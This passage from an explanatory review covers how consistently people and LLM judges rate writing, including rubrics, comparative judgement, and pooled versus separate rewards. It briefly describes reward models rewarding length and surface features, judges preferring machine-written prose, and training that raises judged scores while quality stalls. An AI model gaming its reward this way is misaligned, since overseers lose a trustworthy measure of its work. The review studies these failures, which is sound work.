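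Feng and colleagues also gave their raters an unusually detailed guide. For the task of filling a gap in an article, raters saw a reference passage worth 4 points. A text scored 5 if it was better than the reference and 3 if it was acceptable but worse. A text with factual errors, contradictions, pointless repetition or a mixture of languages scored below 3. Raters first decided whether a text belonged below 3 and only then compared its quality with the reference.

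Such a guide turns part of the task into looking for errors, which people can do more consistently than ranking prose. Diederich's readers had no guide, and each had to decide what merit meant. But the studies also differ in their texts, raters and statistics, so we can't tell how much of the difference in agreement comes from the guide.

A guide can also raise agreement without making the scores more valid. Raters who all compare a text with the same reference passage may agree that the text is worse when it is only different. Feng and colleagues partly guarded against this by first comparing the human references with the output of three models and replacing the reference in the 10.5% of cases where a model's text was better. But the raters still saw only one example of a good answer where several might have been possible.

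### Agreement by kind of text

The table lists the main results. They use different statistics, so a kappa of 0.4 would not represent the same level of agreement as a correlation of 0.4.

| Kind of text | Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Diederich and colleagues | General merit, in nine piles | Median correlation 0.31 |
| Journal manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues | Reviewers' ratings and recommendations | Mean kappa 0.17, mean ICC 0.34 |
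| Conference papers | NeurIPS, 2014 and 2021 | Acceptance, by two committees | 74% and 77%, kappa about 0.33 and 0.34 |
| Grant proposals | *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* | Reviewers' ratings | Reliability mostly 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Professional and machine stories | Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) | Fourteen yes-or-no tests | Kappa 0.41, correlation of totals 0.69 |
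| Pairs of machine stories | Motwani and colleagues | Better story overall | Kappa 0.55 |
| Sets of very short stories | Sahu and colleagues | Creativity, diversity, quality | Kappa 0.72, 0.42, −0.17 |
| Debate arguments | Wachsmuth and colleagues | Fifteen qualities | Alpha about 0.25 to 0.5, for the closest pair |
| Machine texts in many genres | Feng and colleagues | Quality from 1 to 5, with a detailed guide | Kappa 0.71, correlation 0.87 |
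| Research reports | Lv and colleagues | Better report overall | 71.4%, kappa 0.43 |
| Assistant answers | Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking, with helpfulness first | 73% to 77% |
| Assistant answers | Zheng and colleagues | Better answer | 81% without ties, 63% with them |
| Assistant answers | Wang, Dong and colleagues | Helpfulness on a five-point scale | Weighted kappa about 0.79, after filtering |

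People agree most when one text is plainly better than another or contains errors that anyone can point to. The studies of arguments and of professional and machine stories both found that people also tend to agree more about a text as a whole than about its separate qualities. This makes rubrics less reliable, because they depend on separate judgements, although combining enough of those judgements recovers some of the reliability.

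People agree least about emotional appeal, whether an argument has dealt with the likely objections, and the general quality of similar texts. The evidence on originality and creativity is mixed. The only high agreement figure for creativity comes from 14 prompts, and it is for sets of stories, which, unlike single stories, can differ in variety.

People can agree about a quality that is hard to describe. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,200 concepts by having one language model label texts according to a concept and another work out the concept from the labels. Models could convey some concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. They did poorly on others, such as comic voice, and larger models seemed likely to do poorly on them too. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of these difficult concepts.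 Editors may therefore agree about comic voice without being able to write a criterion that would let a language model identify it.

The evidence is thinnest for usefulness. Lv and colleagues asked their experts to consider it, and Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to put helpfulness first, but in both studies the raters were mostly judging on behalf of someone else. For example, a contractor might rank two explanations of tidal power without needing either for an essay. High agreement among such raters shows that they have similar ideas of what would help a reader, but those ideas could be wrong.

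## Why do people disagree, and can the disagreement be reduced?

Two editors may give the same article different marks because one wasn't paying attention or marks more strictly, or because they understood the instructions differently or have different tastes. Closer supervision may reduce inattention, but it won't change an editor's taste. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the texts, the task and the people, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. The causes also combine, as when readers from different backgrounds interpret the same ambiguous sentence in consistently different ways.

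### Careless and dishonest rating

Some raters use AI to do their rating. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who rate and criticise chatbot answers on OpenAI projects. Two said that companies had dismissed people for using AI this way, and one contractor who admitted doing so shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, says it immediately removes anyone it catches.

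A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. All four spoke anonymously, and nobody knows what share of ratings is dishonest.

Random choices by a small share of raters have a limited effect. Suppose two honest raters agree on 80% of pairs of answers. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, agreement falls to about 74%, and the better answer's average lead in votes shrinks by a tenth. If that tenth always choose the answer they think is worse, agreement falls to 69% and the lead shrinks by a fifth. The better answer still leads on average in both cases.

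Contractors who ask a chatbot which response is better may do more harm, even though their work looks more reliable. Two people who consult the same chatbot will usually give the same verdict, so a company that selects raters for their agreement could favour them. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences, and averaging over more such raters wouldn't remove those preferences.

Repeating some pairs in the opposite order would expose people who choose at random, because they would contradict themselves about half the time. It wouldn't expose people who always pick the worse answer or follow a chatbot's choices. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and may not use AI detection tools, which the document considers unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast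 work. They can check wording and punctuation only in written comments, so when a contractor just chooses between two answers, they can check only the speed.

### Strictness and use of the scale

Subtracting each editor's average mark from their marks can correct for strictness, but not when a different editor marks each draft, because strictness then can't be separated from quality. If quality, strictness and random error all have the same variance, a third of the variation in marks comes from quality. Removing the differences in strictness raises that share to half, and the rest is random error.

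Examination boards try to reduce such differences by training markers, who score sample scripts, compare their marks with an agreed mark and discuss the gaps. This can make a strict marker's scores more like those of other markers and settle what a criterion means. It can also teach markers to favour the middle of the scale, where a mark is never very far from anyone else's. Agreement then improves partly because the marks show less of the difference in quality between scripts.

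In *comparative judgement*, judges pick the better of two scripts instead of scoring each on a scale, which avoids differences in how strictly they score. A Bradley–Terry model can then turn these choices into scores, as it does for reward models. The idea of comparative judgement goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s.

It takes a fair number of comparisons to get a reliable score. If a script meets n others of similar quality whose scores are already well known, the error variance of its own score is about 4/n in Bradley–Terry units. For scripts whose true scores have variance σ²:

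reliability ≈ σ² / (σ² + 4/n)

With σ² = 1, ten comparisons per script give a reliability of 0.71, and 36 give 0.90. A thousand scripts with ten comparisons each need 5,000 choices, because each choice compares two scripts. If the scripts are more alike, as drafts from one policy tend to be, and σ² is 0.25, ten comparisons per script give a reliability of only 0.38.

*DOCREWARD* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of document pairs with the same text but different layouts, either comparing the two documents or scoring each separately. GPT-4o matched the human preference in 63.3% of pairs when comparing and 54.9% when scoring separately. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.9% and 67.7%. Some small models fell below 50% when scoring separately, probably because equal scores counted as mistakes, so comparison may help partly because it forces a choice. People may benefit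 more or less from comparison than language models do.

### Vague criteria

Raters can follow the same instructions and still disagree. Asked to choose the better of two explanations of tidal power, one rater may prefer the shorter answer and another the more complete one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in existing collections of human preferences into ten categories. Most came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in the style of the answers, rather than from simple noise.

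Clearer instructions should reduce disagreement on underspecified tasks. If a request specifies 200 words for a twelve-year-old, raters no longer have to guess how long the answer should be. They may still disagree about whether it should have headings or a friendly tone, but unclear instructions are no longer the cause.

An *analytic rubric*, in which raters mark each quality separately, is another attempt to make criteria clear. It seems to work best when each criterion refers to something raters can see. Liu and colleagues had three doctoral students rank documents by layout, using guidelines on margins, heading levels, text size, alignment and page numbers. Although the students came from different fields (computer science and mathematics, marketing, and design), their average kappa was 0.834, higher than almost any figure for prose.

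The task was also unusually easy. The documents in each group had nearly identical wording, so nobody had to weigh a clear page against a better argument. The students also saw the original human-made document as a reference, although the guidelines warned that it might not be the best. The study doesn't show how well they would have agreed without the guidelines. The experts who rated debate arguments on 15 qualities agreed less about some of those qualities than about the argument as a whole, so naming separate qualities isn't enough to produce agreement.

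### Expert and general readers

Careful people who compare the same texts and answer the same question still differ in taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) measured these differences by giving the same pairs of texts to 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public.

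The MFA writers also wrote the human passages, each up to 450 words long and in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. They worked from a description of the style, 20 sample passages and a summary of the content. Three commercial language models got the same instructions. In a second round, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. Readers compared a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

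The table shows how often readers chose the machine's passage. The study reports the figures for the trained models, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Models trained on the author's books, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
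| Models trained on the author's books, closeness to style | 74% | 80% |

The groups disagreed about the quality of the prompted models' prose, which the trained writers disliked and the general readers slightly preferred to the human passages. After the models were trained on an author's books, both groups preferred the models' passages, the general readers by a wider margin.

Readers' explanations suggest that experts and lay readers disagree because they look for different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that 131 lay readers and the same 28 experts gave for their choices. The lay readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a passage easier to follow. The experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

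The experts also seem to have disliked the habits of machine prose. They were less likely to choose a prompted passage the more confidently a detection program classed it as machine-written, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to these habits. The program flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the passages from models trained on an author's books.

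Choosing expert raters produced more agreement. For the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. For the passages by the trained models, it was 0.67 and 0.12. Both groups compared passages instead of rating them on a scale, so using comparisons was not enough to make the general readers agree.

A large enough group of general readers can measure the public's average taste about as reliably as a few experts can measure the average taste of experts, even though the general readers' kappa was only 0.08. If we treat that kappa as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for the average of the 19 general readers who judged each pair. The same method gives 0.68 for the three experts who judged each pair. Some general readers may have been careless, but random choices would have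 split evenly, so they can't explain a 70% preference.

The experts may agree partly because they trained in similar programmes. Their colleagues wrote the human passages, but loyalty to a shared style can't fully explain the agreement, because the experts preferred the trained models' passages to their colleagues'. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the experts that they had preferred machine writing, some questioned their own criteria and others began to define good writing by the process and intention behind it. Developers who want a verdict on the text alone should therefore hide who wrote it from the judges.

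The study's percentages may not hold for newer models or for writers working in their own style, because its models date from 2024 and all the passages were short imitations. The disagreement matters for a reward because training on each group's judgements would have pushed the prompted models in opposite directions.

### The cost of forced agreement

Developers could raise agreement by dropping every criterion that raters disagree on. A rubric for the tidal power article would still score headings and margins but might no longer score insight and voice. The total score might then be a worse measure of the article's quality.

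A criterion is useful to the extent that its marks follow the quality that readers care about. If raters' errors are independent, that depends on two things:

correlation of marks with quality = √reliability × correlation of criterion with quality

Suppose layout has a reliability of 0.83 but correlates only 0.2 with usefulness, while insight has a reliability of 0.30 but correlates 0.7 with it.

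| | Layout | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Average of five raters | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Even with one rater, the criterion that people disagree about is twice as informative as layout. Adding raters improves that criterion a good deal but has almost no effect on layout. A developer who selected criteria by agreement alone would therefore keep layout, the less informative of the two.

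Layout is an easy target for a reward model. DocReward, which Liu and colleagues built, matched human preferences on layout 82.3% of the time. It also worked as a reward. People ranked documents from six versions of two models, with 1 as the best rank. Adding DocReward to a rule that checked whether the text was still intact improved the average rank of a small coding model from 4.06 to 2.84, and that of GPT-4o from 2.70 to 2.02.

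By design, DocReward ignores how well the text is written, so a beautifully formatted article full of errors could still score highly. That is reasonable for a tool that formats finished documents, but the high agreement among DocReward's annotators doesn't justify using it as a general measure of quality.

Even the training labels partly treated similarity to a human-made document as quality. When a human-made document was paired with a machine-made one, the researchers always labelled the human-made one as better. When both documents were machine-made, a language model labelled them by comparing each with the human original. These labels matched experts' verdicts on 92.5% of 120 pairs, but they would penalise a good layout that looked unlike the original.

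### Tastes that are hard to put into words

Developers may also drop a criterion because nobody can describe it well enough for a judge to apply. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues tested how much of a concept one language model can convey to another. The first model labelled texts yes or no according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second saw about 30 labelled texts but not the prompt, and wrote its own prompt to explain the labels.

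The researchers then applied both prompts to new texts and compared the two sets of labels using *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about one set from the other. If the two prompts sort the texts in the same way, the concept has been communicated, even if the wording is completely different. For comparison, they included simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

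The researchers repeated the test with 14 models of different sizes, searched for the most effective wording for each concept, and fitted a curve to see whether stronger models did better.

| Result | Number of concepts | Typical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Models already convey them about as well as simple rules | 321 | Local devices, such as a joke's set-up and punchline |
| Results are still improving with stronger models | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
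| Results level off below the simple rules | 65 | A persona kept up across many works, a community's in-jokes |

The 65 concepts that levelled off often depend on who wrote a text and who it was written for. Most came from humour, peer review and choosing stories for news homepages, with a few from creative writing. Showing the receiver 90 labelled texts didn't help, nor did using GPT-5.6, a much stronger model. Adding examples to the prompts made almost no difference on average.

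People don't necessarily find these concepts difficult. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of those (the 76% mentioned earlier). For example, trained coders who looked for parody in television scenes reached an alpha of 0.82. The researchers found no studies for the remaining 28 concepts, so the percentage could be quite different for all 65. People also often disagree about concepts that models could convey or were getting better at. Of these, 679 had published studies, and people agreed poorly on 53%. One was how much laughter a joke would get, with an alpha of 0.12.

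The results are mildly encouraging for an editor who wants to write her taste into a rubric. Only about 5% of the concepts levelled off, and definitions and explanations usually helped with the rest. But if her criterion is comic voice, a longer description or a larger judge may not help much, and she might do better to train a reward model on her choices between texts.

The study doesn't show that such a reward model would succeed, because it didn't train models on many human choices for each concept. It also leaves open whether some description could work for a human reader. The main measure uses no human labels, so a transmitter could convey a mistaken concept of comic voice perfectly. A transmitter with no clear concept of it would have nothing to convey. In the domains with human labels, prompts that transmitted better tended to match people better, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.68.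 The boundaries between the three groups are also uncertain, since 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

### One reward or several

If differences of taste are real, developers have to decide whose taste to reward. They can pool everyone's judgements into one reward, or keep separate rewards for different groups or individual readers.

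Pooling judgements across groups makes better use of limited data. If 3,000 comparisons come from ten equal groups, each group has only 300, and the random error in its estimates is about three times as large as in the pooled estimate. A developer may also not know which group a new user belongs to. The best evidence for pooling comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues. Their two groups disagreed about the prompted models, but both preferred the models trained on an author's books. Some conflicts of taste may therefore disappear as the writing improves, and training on a single reward could achieve most of the possible improvement.

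The argument for separate rewards is that a pooled reward makes it hard to see whose preferences it reflects. In the same study, a pool with equal numbers of experts and general readers would have chosen the prompted models' passages 42% of the time. If more than about 77% of the raters had been general readers, the pool would have preferred them. Whether training favoured the models' style would then depend on the proportion of experts and general readers the company happened to hire.

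Pooling readers' judgements can also hide their disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model gives two articles the same score whether readers are sharply divided between them or indifferent. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models of this kind do not account for such divisions.

Developers don't have to choose between the extremes. With *partial pooling*, they estimate a group's preference as a weighted average of its own judgements and everyone's. The weight on the group's own n judgements is:

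w = n / (n + variance of one judgement / variance between groups)

In the study of prompted prose, the rates at which the two groups preferred the machine's writing were each about 15 percentage points from the midpoint between them, which gives a between-group variance of 0.0225. A single yes-or-no choice has a variance of about 0.25. A group's own average would therefore get a weight of 0.47 with ten judgements and 0.90 with a hundred, and the rest of the weight would go to the pooled average.

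Separate rewards make most sense when readers have different needs and the person requesting the article can say who will read it. A single reward model could provide these rewards if its input included the intended reader. Labels such as "expert" and "general reader" help less with differences in taste, because two general readers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. A reward for general readers as a group would still average over their different tastes, and learning one reader's taste would take dozens of judgements from that reader.

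## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

An LLM judge can score every draft in training, but developers need to know whether its verdicts are consistent and whether they match the verdicts of the people it replaces. Its verdicts can be very consistent and still differ from people's much of the time.

### Consistency

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers had AI systems write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An author of each paper chose what the follow-up should investigate and listed the conditions it had to meet. These conditions became the rubric, and an LLM judge checked each follow-up's text, code and experimental records against it.

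To test consistency, the researchers had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. The table shows how often all four gradings agreed.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Single criterion about the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single criterion about honesty | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on single criteria but much less consistent on the overall grade. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, so a changed verdict on one criterion affected the grade only when the submission met all the others. Claude's inconsistent verdicts seem to have fallen more often on the criteria that decided the grade.

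GPT-6 Astra graded 52 submissions four times each on whether they were both honest and complete, and it rejected every submission every time. Its grades were more consistent on this question than on any other, but that doesn't show it can tell which submissions meet the standard.

### Agreement with experts

Lee and colleagues therefore compared the judge with scientists who had written the original papers. One author of each paper read three of the follow-ups without knowing which AI system had written them, then said whether each had achieved its aim, what its main weaknesses were, and whether its quality and impact came close to the original's. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and, if it did, whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

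| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its stated aim? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What would a reviewer call its main weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Are its quality and impact close to the original's? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages the study reports. Its main figure for quality and impact, 68.68%, is an average across papers and excludes criticisms that no criterion covered. With each criticism weighted equally, the judge found 35 of the 55 covered criticisms (64%), or 35 of all 73 criticisms the experts made (48%).

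The perfect result on stated aims is weaker evidence than it seems. The test counted only criticisms, so a judge that failed every submission on every criterion would have matched all 41. The test also couldn't show whether the judge recognises a successful follow-up, because none of the 135 submissions in the study met all the conditions.

Most of the criticisms that the judge missed required subjective judgement. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without using it to explain why the new method took the form it did. Two criteria covered this point, but the judge rated the paper well on both because it compared its method with several earlier ones. Another expert objected that the papers didn't tell a story. Lee and colleagues doubt that a criterion could capture this, and leave judgements of scientific merit to experts.

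Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *R2-Write*, where they trained a model to find and fix faults in its own drafts. They needed a judge for the training, so they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 use rubrics to score 50 creative texts and 50 reports written by a model. Three experts then read each judge's scores and reasons, and on average agreed with them 90.3% of the time.

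The 90.3% figure may overstate how often experts scoring the texts on their own would have given the same scores as the judge. An expert who would have given a story 5 out of 10 may accept a 7 after reading a plausible argument for it. A fairer test would have had the experts score the texts before they saw the judge's scores.

The researchers also point out that the three judges gave similar scores, with averages for general quality ranging from 7.05 to 7.35 out of 10. But similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about particular texts, since a judge that gave every text a 7 would also have had a similar average.

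RAND, an American research organisation, measured how far LLM judges' rubric-based scores were from the correct scores. The average error was between 9 and 25 percentage points, depending on the judge. The best judge did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. An error of 9 points may be acceptable for telling a strong system from a weak one, but it could easily reverse the order of similar drafts unless the judge makes the same error on all of them.

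### Research ideas

The largest comparison of LLM judges with experts concerns ideas, not prose. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed from those papers. In response, 6,749 scientists submitted 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each idea's novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and appeal as something to pursue.

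The researchers gave three language models the same instructions and 1-to-9 rating scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models mostly gave ratings slightly above the middle of the scale, and when the researchers encouraged them to use extreme ratings, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33. Asking a model to judge from the scientist's point of view usually helped, but only slightly.

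The correlation may be low partly because the scientists' ratings are noisy. If one scientist's rating is about as reliable as one journal reviewer's, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only 0.58, the limit calculated earlier. A judge that reached 0.35 would then correlate at about 0.60 with true quality, roughly the same as a single reviewer. If the scientists' ratings have a reliability of 0.70, the judge's correlation with true quality would be only about 0.42. Bao and colleagues collected ratings from scientists who wrote the papers behind the ideas, and these ratings don't show how closely a second, independent scientist would have agreed.

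The researchers also paired ideas that the same scientist had rated differently, and tested whether automatic judges ranked them in the same order as the scientist had.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, a model that searches the web | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
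| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

A result of 41% is worse than guessing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model preferred the less feasible ideas. Each judge scored the two ideas separately, and a judge that mostly gives scores near the middle of the scale produces many ties. If it gives equal scores to 30% of the pairs and orders 60% of the rest correctly, it gets only 42% of all pairs right.

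Having the judge compare texts directly can reduce ties. In a separate experiment, Liu, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on WritingBench, where an automatic judge, not human readers, gives the scores. The untrained model scored 71.8 out of 100. Training it on a judge's marks raised the score to 75.2, and training it on the judge's comparisons with a good reference text raised it to 77.9.

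The trained reward models in the table did much better. Bao and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and trained it on the scientists' preferences with the Bradley–Terry method, adjusted for the size of the gap between the two ratings. They compared its accuracy with the 61% agreement they measured between reviewers of conference papers, but this is only a rough guide because the reviewers were judging whole papers.

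The ratings may also reflect more than the quality of the ideas. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They considered these ideas more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn this preference.

### Creative writing

If only one of two texts contains errors, a judge can pick the better one without any sense of style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) therefore introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of pairs of creative texts that people compared, chosen so that a judge can't identify the preferred text from objective signs of quality such as correctness and length.

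Ordinary reward models, which read a text and output a single number, matched people's preferences in 52.7% of the pairs, barely better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before judging reached 81.8%. In the earlier test with screenwriters, models that reasoned first also did better, but by a smaller margin.

Size and general reasoning ability don't seem to explain the difference. Models with 27 billion parameters did worse than models with 7 billion, and general-purpose models that reason before answering did no better than models trained specifically to judge. So a developer can't assume that the newest large model will be the best judge of stories.

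Individual models' accuracy also varied between genres, from 18.2% to 92%. A judge that is right 18.2% of the time would do much better if developers reversed its verdicts, so it must be relying on something that readers of that genre dislike. Its average accuracy could still be acceptable if it did well in other genres, so developers who want to reward encyclopaedia articles should test the judge on encyclopaedia articles.

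### Length, position and machine-like prose

Longer answers tend to get higher scores. Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models trained on preferences can learn superficial features such as length and formatting. Li and colleagues saw the effect when they asked language models to write missing sections of research papers. Without a length limit, the models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

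Some preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to reduce length bias but also points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Adding the cost of electricity to an article on tidal power makes the article longer and more useful. To measure a judge's length bias, a developer could add 300 words of repetition to an article and compare the scores of the two versions. A good judge would score the longer version lower, or at least no higher.

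A judge that compares two texts may also favour whichever one it reads first. Suppose it picks the better article 80% of the time when that article comes first, but only 60% when it comes second. Developers can ask for a verdict in both orders and treat a change of verdict as a tie. If the two verdicts are otherwise independent, the results are:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
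| Both favour the better article | 48% |
| Both favour the worse article | 8% |
| The verdict changes with the order | 44% |

When the two verdicts agree, the judge is right 86% of the time, compared with an average of 70% for a single run. But this requires running the judge twice on each pair, and 44% of the pairs end in a tie.

LLM judges may also favour prose that resembles their own. This bias is difficult to demonstrate, because a machine-written article that a judge prefers might actually be better. A judge with a mild preference for machine prose would be a poor substitute for the trained writers in the earlier study, who disliked the prompted models' passages, but could be a fair one for the general readers, who slightly preferred them.

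### When judges prefer the machine's version

Li and colleagues looked for this bias in the experiment described earlier, which compared sections of research papers with machine-written replacements. They used the abstract, introduction, related-work section and conclusion from each of 13 computer-science papers, for 52 pairs in total.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each served as both writer and judge. The judge compared the two versions in both orders, without a rubric, and a version won only if the judge chose it as better both times. Depending on which model wrote and which judged, the machine's version won 63.5% to 84.6% of the comparisons, which would be 33 to 44 of the 52 pairs. The rest were ties or wins for the original.

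The researchers controlled for length and position, so neither can explain much of this result. A model's preference for its own text can't fully explain it either, because in some comparisons a judge from one company read text by the other company's model.

Rubrics made the problem worse, raising the share of wins for machine-written sections to the 100% reported earlier. They listed the claims, methods and results that a good section should mention. The machine-written sections scored well because they summarised the whole paper, while human authors left out details that belonged elsewhere.

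To correct this, Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics. In each round, they gave it the average scores of the original and machine-written sections, the examples where the originals had done worst, and the judge's short reasons. They had it revise the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the originals, and told it to use real differences in quality and avoid superficial signs of human authorship. They did not give it the sections themselves or the results for the five papers held back for testing.

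At the start, the original sections from those five papers averaged 3.4 out of 10 and the machine-written ones averaged 7.6, a gap of −4.2. The gap became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The paper also reports that the average for the originals rose to 5.0 and the average for the machine-written sections fell to 2.7. Those averages differ by only 2.3, so they may come from a different round than the peak.

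The new instructions gave the most weight to whether a section kept to its own purpose. They treated leaving things out as a sign of good judgement and penalised details that belonged elsewhere in the paper. The researchers used the same method to develop rubrics for continuing novels and writing sections of Wikipedia articles.

How well the new rubrics worked depended on the model that applied them. The table shows the average gap between the scores of human text and text by Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's models, when different judges used the same rubrics. A negative number means the judge scored the machine's text higher.

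| Judge | Research papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

Qwen3.5-27B, the smallest of the four judges, favoured the human text in research papers but not in stories or Wikipedia articles, so a good rubric isn't always enough to correct a weak judge.

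### What training on the new rubrics achieved

Li and colleagues then used the rubrics as a reward to train Qwen3.5-27B to write. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge used in training, scored the results. The scores below are scaled so that human text gets 10. For research papers, the researchers used three sets of rubrics and counted only each model's lowest score.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
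|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuations of novels | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The story scores improved most. A weak judge during training may partly explain the small improvement on Wikipedia. The best other model for Wikipedia was GPT-5.6, which was also the judge. An earlier blog post by the researchers gave it a lower score of 7.9, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

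The trained model had learned from rubrics very similar to those in the test, so human judgements would be stronger evidence. Li and colleagues compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's section 16 times and the untrained model's twice. For stories, they preferred the trained model's version 19 times out of 20.

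Novaknown notes that these 38 judgements are the only human evidence for the researchers' claim to have solved poor machine writing. They are enough to show that these readers preferred the trained model. Its win rate on the paper sections, based on 18 comparisons, has a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 99%. But all the readers were involved in the research, and they may have recognised the style they had trained the model to produce.

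### Is the published version better?

Neither human test compared a machine-written section with the original. The claim that the judges were wrong therefore depends on assuming that the published version was better.

If independent experts would have preferred the machine's version in 10 of the 52 pairs, a judge that chose it in 33 would have been wrong at least 23 times. If they would have preferred it in 30, the judge might have been wrong only three times. But the rubrics would then favour the worse text in those 30 pairs, because the researchers revised them to favour the original in every pair.

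The assumption is plausible for research papers, whose authors know the work and choose carefully what to include. But the researchers had Muse Spark 1.1, rather than people, rate the writing in 400 papers, and used the 13 with the highest ratings. If language models are poor judges of expert prose, some of the 13 may not be especially well written.

Li and colleagues tested whether the new rubrics respond to quality. They compared GPT-5.6's sections with those from papers whose writing they had classed as high, medium or low quality. The human sections scored higher than GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for the high-quality papers, 0.95 for the medium and 0.37 for the low. A good measure of quality should produce this pattern, but if a language model's ratings also determined the three groups, it may show only that two automatic measures agree.

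The result for the worst papers is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 may write worse sections than those in poorly written papers, or the rubrics may reward habits that distinguish human writers from language models but don't make a section better. For example, the judge is instructed to penalise exact numerical results in an abstract. That rule could help identify the human version, but a doctor searching for the size of a drug's effect may well prefer the abstract that includes the number.

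With GPT-5.6 as the judge, eight of the ten models scored higher than the human text on the second of the three sets of rubrics. GPT-5.6 itself scored highest, with 11.5, but Muse Spark 1.1 scored 11.4.

For the other two tasks, people had already recognised the quality of the writing. The novels used to develop the story rubrics were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and Wikipedia's editors had given the articles one of their two quality marks. These judgements are better grounds for treating the published text as good, but they apply to whole novels and articles. The story test used passages of about 300 words, and a prize-winning novel can easily contain a dull passage of that length.

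Another reason the story task favoured the originals is that the model had to continue in the author's style, and the author's own continuation matches that style best. The published text is therefore a sound standard for imitation, but a new writer's story could be just as good without resembling it.

Nor does a writer's expertise guarantee that readers will prefer the human version, as the earlier study of literary imitations found.

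Developers could test the assumption by asking independent experts to compare the original and machine-written sections without telling them which is which. If the rubrics favour the original in most of the pairs where the experts prefer the machine's version, they are probably detecting who wrote the section instead of how good it is.

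## What happens when a model is trained against judged scores?

Training on a judge's scores usually improves a model at first. If training continues long enough, the scores keep rising while the writing's quality levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

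### Why training raises the bias

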